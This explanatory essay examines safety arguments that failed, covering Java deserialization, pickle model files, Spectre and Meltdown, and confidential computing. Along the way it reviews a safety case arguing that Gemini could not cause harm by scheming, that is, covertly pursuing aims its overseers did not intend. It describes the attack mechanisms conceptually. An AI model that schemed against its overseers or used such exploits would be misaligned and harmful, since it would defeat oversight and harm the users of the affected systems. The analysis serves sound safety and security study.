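# Safe-by-design arguments that later failed, in software and in AI

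## What a safe-by-design argument says, and where it can break

A safe-by-design argument is an argument that a system's structure makes a certain kind of failure impossible. Engineers make such arguments about reactors, operating systems and programming languages, and people who build or study artificial intelligence make them too. For example, suppose a law firm runs a program that counts the words in confidential documents and saves the results in a folder. The program has no network code (instructions for connecting to other computers), so its developer tells the firm that it "cannot send data out". This is a claim about what the program is able to do, and anyone with the source code can check the reason for it.

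The argument needs four premises. The structure premise is that the system has the structure the argument describes, which here means that the program on the firm's computers contains no network code. The exclusion premise is that a system with this structure cannot fail in the specified way if certain stated assumptions hold. For example, the developer might assume that nobody has tampered with the operating system and that no other program copies the results folder off the machine. The environment premise is that these assumptions hold, and will continue to hold, where and how people use the system. The coverage premise is that the failure ruled out is the harm people care about. Here the failure is that text from the documents leaves the computer over a network, and the harm is that outsiders read the documents because the firm used this program.

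A safe-by-design argument has four premises: the system has structure D; any system with D never shows failure F while assumptions A hold; A holds; and harm H cannot happen without F. It follows that the system never shows F, and so H never happens. The reasoning is valid, so if H does happen, at least one premise was false, and people studying the accident can look for which one.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the developer adds a ready-made spelling component that sends unfamiliar words to an online dictionary. The developer's own code still contains no network code, but the installed program does, so the structure premise is false.

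Or suppose the installed program has no network code and the machine is as the developer assumed, but the program can start other programs, including a web browser. Text can then leave through the browser, so the exclusion premise was already false when the developer wrote it.

The environment premise tends to fail later. A year on, the firm turns on a backup service that copies every folder to a remote server. The word counter hasn't changed and the developer's reasoning is as good as before, but one of its assumptions is no longer true. The coverage premise fails if documents can be exposed without crossing a network. For example, if the program keeps a readable working copy of each document and a lawyer leaves the laptop on a train, a stranger can read the files.

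A failure belongs to the environment premise if the argument's author stated the assumption that turned out to be false, and to the exclusion premise if nobody thought to state it. The difference matters because a user can check an assumption only if it is stated.

Most disputes over these premises involve a few terms from computer security. A specification is the exact statement of what a system must or must not do. "No text leaves the computer over a network" is a specification, and the word counter on the lost laptop met it. A threat model is the list of things that designers assume an attacker can do. The word counter's threat model did not include stealing the laptop. The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's guarantee to hold, which for the word counter includes the operating system. A side channel is a path by which information leaks through physical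 effects, such as timing, that the design does not describe. For example, someone who could measure how long the program spends on a document would learn roughly how long the document is.

### Testing and filtering

The developer could instead have defended the word counter by running it for a month on a monitored machine and reporting that nothing left the machine. That result is evidence about the documents and settings tested, and it applies to other cases only by extrapolation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use aircraft to illustrate the contrast in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. They object that much writing on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, treats a system as safe because its developer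 looked for problems before release and found none.

Other things being equal, an argument that a design rules out a failure is stronger than an argument that the failure is unlikely. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. One could answer with a calculation that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into a critical configuration, but a much better answer is that the core does not hold enough fissile material. They argue that proof has the same advantage over statistical testing in software because it covers all conditions, provided that someone has dealt with the doubts about its assumptions.

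That proviso matters a great deal. The reactor claim is about as solid as such claims get, but it doesn't cover the risk to the plant's neighbours from a radioactive spill, which Feakins and colleagues regard as impossible to remove entirely from a working plant. Testing also has a role in a design argument. A month of testing on a monitored machine would quite possibly have exposed the spelling component.

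A third kind of defence is a filter, a separate part that inspects what goes into or comes out of the system and blocks what looks dangerous. The system itself can still fail. *Security Mindset*, a forum post by a practitioner with more than twenty years in computer security, describes an organisation that hired the post's author to test its website every year. Each year the author reported the same weakness in the same form, and the organisation responded by adding patterns to a filter. Changing how the site wrote out its users' text would have removed the fault.

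The most damaging example of this habit may be the memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) attribute about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities reported each year to such errors. They write that decades of research on protecting C and C++ programs had little success. They see two lasting solutions, which are to verify the code mathematically or to write it in a language such as Rust, Go or Python that is meant to keep programmers from making the error. They consider the safety training of today's language models a form of patching, because developers add it to a finished model and it works better against known attacks than new ones.

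Design does not prevent every kind of fault, though. *Security Mindset* describes a years-long search for ways to make whole classes of fault impossible for a developer to introduce, which found workable ones for only about 80 percent of the vulnerabilities in web applications. That figure is one person's estimate, but that person wanted it to be higher, which makes it less likely to be too low.

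In practice, developers combine these defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth, which consists of model alignment, sandboxes (closed environments for running the model), blocking safeguards, and monitoring. These layers support a claim that harm is unlikely, because several would have to fail together, but they do not by themselves show that it is impossible.

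A safe-by-design argument can still include a component that checks another. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple, strongly assured components that check a more complicated one while it runs. If engineers can prove a guard correct, and nothing can bypass it, then "the system cannot do this" is again a claim about the system's structure, and the guard is part of the trusted base.

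### Which failures count as cases

An episode counts as a failed safe-by-design argument only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have put the safety claim on record before the failure, because after an accident it is easy to credit designers with a confidence they never expressed. The failure must be public and of a kind that the claim ruled out. And there must be enough published detail to see which premise was wrong.

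These conditions exclude many cases, including faults that companies repaired quietly and vague assurances that a product is "secure", which don't rule out any specific failure. A collection of failures also doesn't show how many such arguments were made in total, so estimating the probability that one is flawed requires other evidence.

The exact wording of the claim also matters. If the developer wrote only "cannot send data out", the backup service made the claim false. If the developer added "provided that no other program copies the results folder", the claim is still true, but the firm's partners forgot the condition. Both cases count, because people relied on a safety they did not have. The first developer should have thought harder, while the second needed a way to keep the condition attached to the claim in sales brochures and staff briefings.

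Bloomfield and Rushby take the second problem seriously. They name three main ways assurance of AI might go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, its techniques may be too weak for the risks it does address, or it may fail to communicate its claims to the public and others who depend on them. One of their remedies is for the evaluators to write a short statement for whoever deploys the system, explaining why it is safe and in what environment.

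### Safety cases

Safety engineers set out arguments of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. When the subject is wider than safety, the document is called an assurance case. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and fields including aviation, car making and healthcare have adopted it. Many safety cases use diagrams as much as prose, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims branching out below it, and evidence at the end of each branch. Engineers are supposed to start the document when development starts and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

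In Assurance 2.0, the version that Bloomfield and Rushby advocate, the lower claims must together entail the claim above them. Reviewers attach "defeaters", which are recorded doubts that the authors must refute or openly accept as remaining risk. A safety case for the word counter would have the four premises as its branches, and a good defeater for the structure branch would be "Has anyone looked inside the spelling component?"

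Experience with aircraft suggests which premises deserve the most suspicion. Bloomfield and Rushby separate verification, which establishes that the design and its implementation meet the safety requirements, from the earlier work of establishing that those requirements deal with every hazard. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that all of them trace back to the requirements. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the manufacturer had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. In aviation, then, the premises about structure and exclusion have held up, while those about environment and coverage have sometimes failed.

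They list no accidents to support this, and aviation's record depends on slow, expensive checking that ordinary software does not get. They expect AI to be hard to verify because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, and hard to write requirements for because a general-purpose model has no fixed setting.

AI companies have begun to adopt the format. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 卜's Chinese news report on the same guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that a colleague must write a dissent looking for flaws in the case, and that a newly found flaw that could undermine the case must trigger plans to pause the affected training runs.

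The safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what an outside reader finds in such a document. DeepMind claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests indicated that Gemini fell short. The argument depends on the same four premises as one made purely from design, although its last step relies on test results.

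*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and found gaps in all four parts of the argument. DeepMind did not say whether "the model" included the software, memory and tools around it. It limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. It left "severe harm" undefined. It also inferred that a model incapable of stealth would not be dangerous, but software has caused serious damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

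The counterexamples are weaker than they look. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's claim was about a model working against its overseers. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers' assessment of the tests is harder to answer. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They also praised the case for being unusually explicit, but could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on it for any decision or meant it as research.

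Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote that review, gave a broader warning with four other colleagues in August 2026, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood their system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this no longer follows, because developers are under growing time pressure and AI can now produce coherent documents even when no human understands the system. Safety engineers already had a name, "paper safety", for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system should have to show that they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, and challenge it. The group has drafted tests for this, but nobody has taken them yet.

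## Deserialization: when stored data can run as a program

Java's designers explained in detail, before anything went wrong, why the structure of the language would stop certain attacks. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995 along with HotJava, a web browser that could download small programs called applets and run them on the user's computer. Running a stranger's program is normally risky. *Low Level Security in Java*, Yellin's account from inside Sun, lists what nobody would want such a program to do: damage the machine or its data, pass information to outsiders, or use up so many resources that the machine stops working.

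*HotJava*, the security paper that came with Sun's browser, describes several layers of defence. The lowest is the language. A C or C++ program can calculate an address in memory and read or write whatever is there, but a Java program cannot. Each object in a Java program belongs to a class, which defines the object's data and the code that may act on it. Only the class's own code can access data marked "private". The compiler rejects programs that break these rules. Since an attacker could write a compiler that skips the checks, a verifier checks the compiled code before the browser runs it. Another layer prevents downloaded classes from impersonating built-in ones, and the last, the sandbox, restricts the use of files and the network.

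Sun drew strong conclusions from this. The *HotJava* paper said that "a private variable really is private", and gave the example that no other code could extract a credit card number held by billing software. Gosling and McGilton (1995) wrote in *The Java Language Environment* that a safe language plus verification "establishes a base set of guarantees that interfaces cannot be violated". Yellin wrote that Java's type system, unlike that of C, "has no loopholes". He also pointed out that Sun had published the source code, so nobody had to rely on the company's claims.

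Researchers quickly found problems. In November 1995, Wallach and Dean demonstrated several attacks in *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser*. Some worked because the browser failed to enforce its own access rules, which Sun could easily fix. Serialization, which Sun added in 1997, caused a more lasting problem even when it worked as designed.

### Creating objects without their constructors

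A program's objects exist in memory and vanish when the program stops. Serialization turns them into a stream of bytes that the program can save to disk or send to another machine, and deserialization rebuilds them from that stream. In *Pickling State in the Java System*, Riggs, Waldo and colleagues (1996) described Java's version while they were building it at Sun. It was very convenient because, in the simplest case, a programmer only had to mark a class as serializable and Java did the rest.

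A class called Range, which holds a lower and an upper number, shows how this affected Java's guarantees. A program normally creates objects through a constructor, code that sets up a new object and can reject bad values. Range's constructor rejects any pair in which the lower number exceeds the upper one. Both numbers are private, so if the class's other code also keeps them in order, the rest of the program can rely on every Range being valid. The verifier helps by stopping code from using an object before a constructor has initialized it, as Yellin explains.

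Deserialization creates an object without running its class's own constructor. Java reads a class name from the stream, finds that class among those installed with the application, makes a new object of it, and fills in the object's fields, including the private ones, with values from the stream. If someone edits the bytes so that the lower number is 10 and the upper number is 3, the program receives a Range that no ordinary Java code could have produced.

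A badly formed Range might only cause a wrong answer, but rebuilding an object can also run code, which is more serious. Some classes need more than a field-by-field copy, so Java lets a class define a method, readObject, that runs whenever the program deserializes one of its objects. That method may call methods on other objects from the same stream. Whoever wrote the stream chose those objects and their contents, and so partly controls which existing code runs and on what data. With a suitable combination of classes, they can make the application run any command it has permission to run.

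The attack runs only ordinary Java code that the application's owner installed, and the attacker supplies only data. Sun's threat model had concentrated on hostile programs, and the verifier does not stop legitimate code from running in a harmful order.

Java's type checks don't help much either, because Java has to rebuild an object before it can check its type. A programmer who expects a Range writes an instruction to treat the incoming object as one, and Java raises an error if it is something else. By then, Eckenfels and Gregory write in *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability*, "platform code has already created and executed significant logic".

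### What Sun claimed about serialization

The designers knew that the stream was a weak point. Riggs and colleagues warned that someone might forge a file descriptor, the handle a program uses to reach an open file, and gain access they should not have. They also noted that marking data private was not enough to keep it secret, and that "more conservative approaches are needed for production systems".

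Sun nevertheless argued that the feature was safe. In an appendix to the *Java Object Serialization Specification* (1997), it asked whether someone could alter the bytes, "perhaps injecting viruses into Java programs". It answered that only classes that had opted in could take part, and that deserialization could only create new objects, "initialized in a particular fashion", and never overwrite existing ones. Any class that Java loaded during deserialization would go through the usual security checks.

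These statements are mostly accurate, but they would be reassuring only if creating an object were always harmless, and the appendix gives no reason to believe that. It does advise class authors to check the incoming values themselves, because only they know which values make sense.

Sun later made its warnings much stronger. In version 6.0 of the *Java Object Serialization Specification*, it told programmers that readObject is "effectively a public constructor" and that they should assume an adversary had written the stream. It listed the dangers of exposed private data, objects in an illegal state, and forged references to an object's internal parts. These dangers are real, but they concern objects that the programmer meant to receive. The list omitted the possibility that a stream could name a different class and use its code to take over the application.

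### The disclosures of 2015

Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff presented that possibility at a security conference in California on 28 January 2015. According to Apache Commons' *Commons Collections*, Stephen Breen published attack scenarios on 6 November for five products: WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins, WebLogic and OpenNMS. These included some of the most widely used software for running business applications. All five used Apache Commons Collections, a free library of extra data structures that contained a class useful to an attacker.

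The CERT Coordination Center's *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015), an advisory first released on 13 November, added products from Cisco and Unify to the list and gave the vulnerability a base score of 7.5 out of 10. (That score uses an older version of the severity scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer scores below.) The center knew of no full solution. It explained that an attacker could make a program build objects of any class available to it, "whether it uses those classes or not". A library could therefore put an application at risk even if the programmers had installed it for another purpose and never used it for deserialization.

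This made the flaw very hard to repair. The Apache volunteers disabled the dangerous behaviour in their library, but two of them, Eckenfels and Gregory, warned that this would not make applications safe, because attackers could use other classes in the same way. They called fixing the known cases a game of "Whack-a-Mole". They also reported that some applications deserialized incoming objects before checking who had sent them.

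In 2018 Mark Reinhold, chief architect of Java at Oracle, which had bought Sun, told a conference audience that serialization was "a horrible mistake in 1997" and that some of his colleagues had tried to stop it. ADTmag's *Removing Serialization from Java Is a 'Long-Term Goal' at Oracle* (2018) reports his estimate that it had probably been involved in a third of all Java vulnerabilities, and possibly more than half. He was answering a question off the cuff, not citing a count, and "involved" is a loose word. Still, he was well placed to know, and he was criticising his own company's product.

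Brian Goetz, the architect of the Java language, gave a fuller diagnosis in OpenJDK's *Towards Better Serialization*. His main complaint is that serialization works by "magic", meaning privileged mechanisms outside the language. It gives each class an invisible public constructor that its author never wrote. To be safe, the author has to repeat the real constructor's checks in `readObject` and keep the two consistent, and the compiler gives no warning if the author misspells the method's name. Goetz accepts the idea of turning objects into bytes, and thinks the feature was probably critical to Java's success.

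Goetz also thinks the designers attempted too much. The industry at the time expected programs to be built from objects spread across many computers, and the designers wanted to reproduce any network of objects exactly, in working order, on another machine. Most programs turned out to need only the data. Goetz proposes that each class declare what it stores and rebuild its objects through an ordinary constructor or a similar method. The same check would then catch a Range with its numbers in the wrong order, whether it came from ordinary code or from stored data. He concedes that this doesn't help a class whose constructor has no checks.

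### Filters, and formats that cannot name code

Oracle's more immediate response was a filter. *JEP 290* (Riggs, 2016) proposed letting an application inspect the class of each incoming object before Java rebuilds it, and Java 9 included the mechanism. Roger Riggs, who had been first author of the 1996 paper, explicitly left it to others to decide which classes to allow. Oracle's guide *Serialization Filtering* states that "deserialization is code execution". According to the same guide, Java applies no such filter by default, although it supplies built-in ones for its system of calls between machines.

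An application's owner can use the filter in two ways. A reject-list, or blocklist, blocks classes known to be dangerous and allows the rest. Oracle notes that people usually write one after an attack has revealed a problem class. A complete list would have to include every class an attacker could use, alone or in combination, in every library the application has now or will have later, and nobody knows which classes those are. An allow-list names the classes the application expects and refuses the rest, so it keeps out unknown dangerous classes. This is much better, but it still depends on the listed classes being harmless when an attacker chooses their contents, and on programmers not adding to the list whenever something fails to load.

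A stronger defence is a format that cannot name a class or a function. JSON, a common text format, can represent numbers, text, lists and labelled values. When a program reads two numbers from a JSON file to make a Range, its own code passes them to the constructor, so the sender cannot choose which class the program uses. Parameterized database queries, discussed in a later section, rely on a similar separation between instructions and data. Language models lack this separation, which makes prompt injection possible.

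Safety depends on whether the sender's bytes can select code, and changing the format alone doesn't prevent that. A library can read class names out of JSON and still build whatever the sender asks for. Goetz notes that programmers have written dozens of replacement libraries for Java, but most offer a better encoding or more speed, and very few address the security problem.

Java still has serialization. In *Explicitly mark JEP 154 / JDK-8046144 as April Fools joke*, Liang (2025) explained that an old proposal to remove it was not a joke, and that Oracle planned to resume the work once a replacement called Marshalling was available. Inside Java's *Serialization 2 0* (2025) presented an update on Marshalling in November. A month later, slides from Oracle (2025) listed the removal of the programming interface for applets, so Java was dropping the downloaded programs Sun had built its defences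 for before it dropped the feature that bypassed those defences.

### Model files

The CERT Coordination Center's advisory mentioned in passing that programs in Python might have the same problem. Python has a serialization module called pickle, and most machine learning software is written in Python. A pickle file is in effect a short program for rebuilding objects, and it can name functions for Python to call during loading. Python's developers have never denied this, and their documentation warns that the module is not secure and that people should load only data they trust.

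People came to use pickle in a way that went against that warning. A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are large arrays of numbers, and PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, used pickle to save them. Researchers published these files and strangers downloaded them. Most users saw a file of weights as data and didn't think of opening one as running a program from the internet.

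Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for public download, introduced a replacement called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the arrays' numbers. It has no field for naming a function. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the format and its software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. The trusted base still includes the program that reads the file, but that program has a far simpler job than rebuilding arbitrary objects. The guarantee doesn't cover any Python code that a publisher distributes with the weights, or what the model does once someone runs it.

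PyTorch's developers restricted pickle instead. In 2022 they added a "weights only" mode based on an allow-list, which was supposed to accept only arrays, simple values and a short list of approved types. The documentation warned that loading was insecure unless the mode was on, which readers reasonably took to mean that loading was safe when it was on. In January 2025, with version 2.6, the developers made the mode the default.

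That April they published the vulnerability under the public identifier CVE-2025-32434. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even when the user had turned on the restricted mode. The advisory rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6 had already fixed it, but careful users of older versions had been relying on a restriction that didn't work. The episode shows why it is risky to keep a format that can express function calls and then try to forbid most of them, since every path through the loader has to enforce the rule. It doesn't show that allow-lists are useless, because the restricted mode was surely safer than loading files without it.

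The same fault appeared in React, a popular library for building web pages. Its Server Components feature runs part of an application on the server, which decodes values that browsers send back. On 3 December 2025, React's developers disclosed CVE-2025-55182, a flaw in that decoding that let anyone who could reach an affected server run code on it without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10. An application could be vulnerable even if it defined none of the server functions the decoder was meant to support. React is a weaker example of a failed safety argument than Java or PyTorch, because it is hard to point to an earlier claim that the decoder was safe by design. But the case suggests that programmers had not learned from ten years of warnings about Java to recognise the problem elsewhere.

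### The premises that failed

Sun's two arguments failed at different premises. The attacks of 2015 did not refute the part of the 1995 argument about programs written in Java, because they needed neither a forged pointer nor code that could deceive the verifier. But the argument also relied on objects being created only through their constructors, which stopped being true of Java in 1997. This made the structure premise false, much as adding a spelling component did for the word counter.

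In its 1997 argument, Sun described the structure of serialization accurately, but the exclusion premise was wrong. The argument depended on no installed class being able to do harm while Java rebuilt an object of that class from hostile data. Sun never stated this assumption, so the people who wrote and installed Java libraries over the following years had no reason to check it.

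## Speculative execution: when the hardware does more than its description says

Sun's argument that a private variable stays private assumed that the processor carries out code correctly. So did similar arguments about other type-safe languages that, like Java, keep a program from reading arbitrary memory. Under that assumption, if the language confines each piece of code to its own data, one piece should not be able to learn another's secrets, even when both share memory.

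The processor also separates programs directly. An operating system runs each program as a process with its own address space, the set of memory locations it can use, and the processor blocks reads outside that space. It also keeps ordinary programs out of memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Some designers relied on the language alone for this job. Microsoft's Singularity, an experimental operating system that Galen Hunt and James Larus described in 2007, could run many programs in one address space, separated only by a memory-safe language. Running scripts from several sites in one web browser process carried a similar risk. On 3 January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that read memory across both kinds of boundary.

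### Discarded work that leaves a trace

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, and the program's next step often depends on that value. Instead of waiting, a fast processor predicts which way the program will go, usually from what happened before, saves a checkpoint, and continues along the predicted path. This saves time if the prediction was right; if it was wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint, discards the work and takes the correct path. This is called speculative execution, and essentially every high-performance processor uses it.

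A cache also saves time. It keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast store, so a second read of the same location is much quicker than the first.

Suppose a script tries to read item 1,000 in a list of 100 items. A safe language inserts a check that will block the read. But because the check has always passed before, the processor predicts that it will pass again and briefly reads whatever lies where item 1,000 would be, which could be part of a password for another website. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, leaving the script's variables as if the read had never happened. But the cache has changed, in a way that can depend on the value the processor read. Some later reads will then be slightly faster, and a program with a clock can detect the difference.

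Engineers knew that processors ran instructions they later had to undo. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that engineers had assumed this did not affect security, because the processor reversed the effects. The paper showed that this assumption was wrong for Intel and AMD chips and for the Arm-based Samsung and Qualcomm chips in popular phones. In one test, the researchers read the entire memory of a victim program they had written. In another, JavaScript code read data from the browser process that was running it.

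Researchers had used timing attacks against encryption since 1996, but those attacks relied on calculations that a program was supposed to perform, so cryptographers could protect the few programs that handled keys. Spectre used calculations that should never have happened to expose data that no program was using at the time.

The two attacks broke different premises. Meltdown worked because some chips let speculative instructions read the kernel's memory before the permission check took effect, which Kocher and colleagues described as a flaw specific to Intel. The structure premise, that the chip blocked such reads, was therefore false. KAISER, a change to operating systems, dealt with Meltdown but did not protect against Spectre, which worked on chips that followed their manuals. In that case the argument failed at the exclusion premise, because it relied on the unstated assumption that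 discarded work leaves nothing behind for a program to measure.

### A correct processor can still leak

A processor's manual describes what each instruction does to memory and to the registers (the small stores that hold the values in use), but it leaves out most of what determines how long an instruction takes. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model of this gap in *Spectre is here to stay*. They were Google engineers who worked on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

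In the paper's model, the architectural state, σ, is what the manual describes: the registers, the memory and the program's current position. An architecture is a function that takes a program and a state and returns the next state. The chip has a larger microarchitectural state, μ, which also includes the cache's contents and the records used for predictions. A mapping R removes this extra detail, so that R(μ) = σ. Each architectural state corresponds to at least one microarchitectural state, and usually to a great many.

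A chip counts as correct if, whenever the architecture leads from σ to σ′, the chip leads from some μ with R(μ) = σ to some μ′ with R(μ′) = σ′. This definition leaves open which μ′ the chip reaches. Consider a program that handles a secret bit, erases it, and ends in the same architectural state whether the bit was 0 or 1. The chip may end in μ₀ in one case and μ₁ in the other, with R(μ₀) = R(μ₁). It has met the definition in full, and the secret survives in the difference between μ₀ and μ₁. A mathematical proof that the chip is correct would not rule this out. (The proof of the seL4 kernel, which the next section covers, explicitly set timing aside.)

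Programs can use a clock to infer the microarchitectural state, which no ordinary instruction reports, because they run faster from some of these states than from others. Mcilroy and colleagues show that giving programs only a coarse clock slows this leak but doesn't close it. A read from the fastest cache might take 3 cycles and a read that misses it 12, a difference of 3 nanoseconds at 3 gigahertz. The clocks that programming languages offer typically tick once every 1,000 nanoseconds, so a program can make the difference last a whole tick by repeating the operation about 330 times.

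They argue that nearly every optimization can leak in this way. An optimization is worth having only if it keeps saving time however long a program runs, so a program can always repeat it until the saving is large enough to measure. A chip could hide the saving by making the program wait for the same amount of time, but that would cancel the benefit. They therefore regard the leaks as part of optimization itself. The chips met their specifications, so the leaks do not count as bugs.

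This general argument covers only traces of what a chip has done, and a trace is harmless if the chip never accessed the secret. Speculation makes the problem so serious because it can cause the chip to access data that the program has no right to read. The researchers concluded that, on most chips of the time, a program that obeyed every rule of its language could read any memory in its process if it had some kind of clock. They call such a program a "universal read gadget". Their own versions leaked more than 1,000 bytes per second in C++, with 99.99 percent accuracy, and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a coarse clock.

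They found vulnerabilities in ordinary features of programming languages, including bounds-checked lists, objects of different classes and functions that accept a varying number of arguments. They therefore concluded that language rules could not protect secrets within a shared address space. The conclusion applies to the hardware they studied. A chip that never speculated would still leak information through timing, but not in this way. They described how to design fast chips without the problem as a completely open question.

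### Separate processes for separate sites

The Google team first tried to repair V8. Placing a barrier to speculation at every branch, where a program chooses between paths, made JavaScript run 2.8 times slower on a standard benchmark called Octane. Replacing the jumps that attackers could redirect made it 1.52 times slower. Forcing any out-of-range position in a list back into range, even during speculation, caused a 10 percent slowdown. Extending that method to other kinds of check caused a 19 percent slowdown.

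They could prove, within their model, that this last method stops a program from reading secrets after the chip mispredicts a check. But the protection was fragile in practice. The added instructions matter only when the chip has guessed wrong, so in the architectural view they do nothing. One engineer working on V8 added an optimization that unintentionally removed some of them.

The proof also covered only one of the four kinds of attack that the team studied. In another, Variant 4, the chip wrongly guesses that a read doesn't depend on an earlier, unfinished write, and uses an out-of-date value. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of," the team wrote. A defence would have meant redesigning much of V8's compiler and checking millions of lines of browser code, with no guarantee that the result would be complete.

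Google instead moved the security boundary to the process. Under site isolation, Chrome runs pages from different sites in different processes, so a malicious page no longer shares an address space with a bank's. Google said in July 2018 that this used about 10 to 13 percent more memory. A malicious page can still read its own process's memory, but that memory should no longer contain much worth stealing. Site isolation is a better defence than trying to stop every leak, although it depends on the hardware keeping processes apart, and attacks across that boundary needed separate fixes. In September 2026, *Branch Target Reuse*, a paper from the hardware security research group VUSec, noted that Firefox had not yet fully deployed site isolation.

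MIT Technology Review, in its account of the Google paper, wrote that Intel's redesign reportedly reduced performance by up to 14 percent, and that nobody then knew of an attack outside research laboratories. There was therefore much stronger evidence that the safety argument had failed than that the failure had caused harm, and companies had to decide how much speed to sacrifice based on demonstrations.

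### Secure enclaves

Intel had meanwhile made a stronger claim about isolation. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, let a program keep code and data in an enclave, a part of memory that the processor encrypts and protects even from the machine's own operating system. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the enclave's software to a remote user. Later systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. The industry calls this confidential computing. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes its promise as letting customers run sensitive work without trusting the cloud provider.

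In August 2018, researchers announced Foreshadow, a Meltdown-related attack that read the contents of SGX enclaves. It also extracted the keys that Intel's chips used to sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected program look like a genuine enclave. Foreshadow did not need a mistake in the enclave's code, so even a careful developer could not have prevented it, although Intel had told developers that guarding against side channels was their responsibility. Intel had to change the microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) and later the chips themselves.

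The next attacks used physical access. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all published in 2025, each used a device attached between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50. Between them, the attacks defeated protections in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models.

That reply is accurate, and the failure was in the environment premise, since the vendors had stated the assumption that turned out to be false. But the reply also weakens the main reason to buy confidential computing, which is to avoid trusting the cloud provider, whose staff can touch the machines. A customer who relies on locked doors and background checks at the data centre is still trusting the provider, though perhaps with good reason.

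The attack devices have since become more practical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a small board that an attacker can install in minutes and that works at the full speed of current server memory. The board makes the memory discard some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The attacker also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

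Encryption does not help, because the old data was encrypted correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a freshness guarantee, which would prove that data is the latest version. Intel's first version of SGX provided this guarantee, but only for a small region of memory. The newer systems dropped it to handle large cloud workloads. On TDX, the researchers could forge attestations. A customer who knew the memory was encrypted might easily have assumed it was also up to date.

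Two other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, so the vendors cannot give the same reply. XCA presents a software-only attack on SEV-SNP by a malicious hypervisor. The hypervisor is the program that runs a cloud company's virtual machines, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from it. AMD's security processor passed its start-up checks even though critical memory protections had not been set. The hypervisor could then read and change a customer's memory or forge an attestation. The structure premise was false because the machine lacked the protection that the argument described.

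*SKYFALL*, due to appear at a security conference in 2027, describes another attack involving the cache. AMD's processors use a short code computed from an address to guess where in the cache a piece of data is, and two different addresses can have the same code. Privileged software could exploit this to recover data from protected virtual machines. The attack used gaps in the fixes AMD had already issued for an earlier family of attacks on the same mechanism.

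These weaknesses also affect private AI services. If a user wants a model on a company's server to summarise personal messages, they have to send the messages there. The company can run the model in an enclave and use attestation to show users that its staff cannot read the messages. Meta's Private Processing, which supplies AI features for WhatsApp, takes this approach.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Private Processing was among the systems affected by a weakness in how attestation is combined with an encrypted connection. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a user's device check a genuine enclave and then redirect the connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The coverage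 premise failed because the protocol focused on whether the software was genuine, while users care about where their messages go.

TEE.fail had already raised a similar problem for AI hardware. An attacker with keys taken from a server's processor could make work on Nvidia's AI chips appear protected when it was not.

### New variants in 2026

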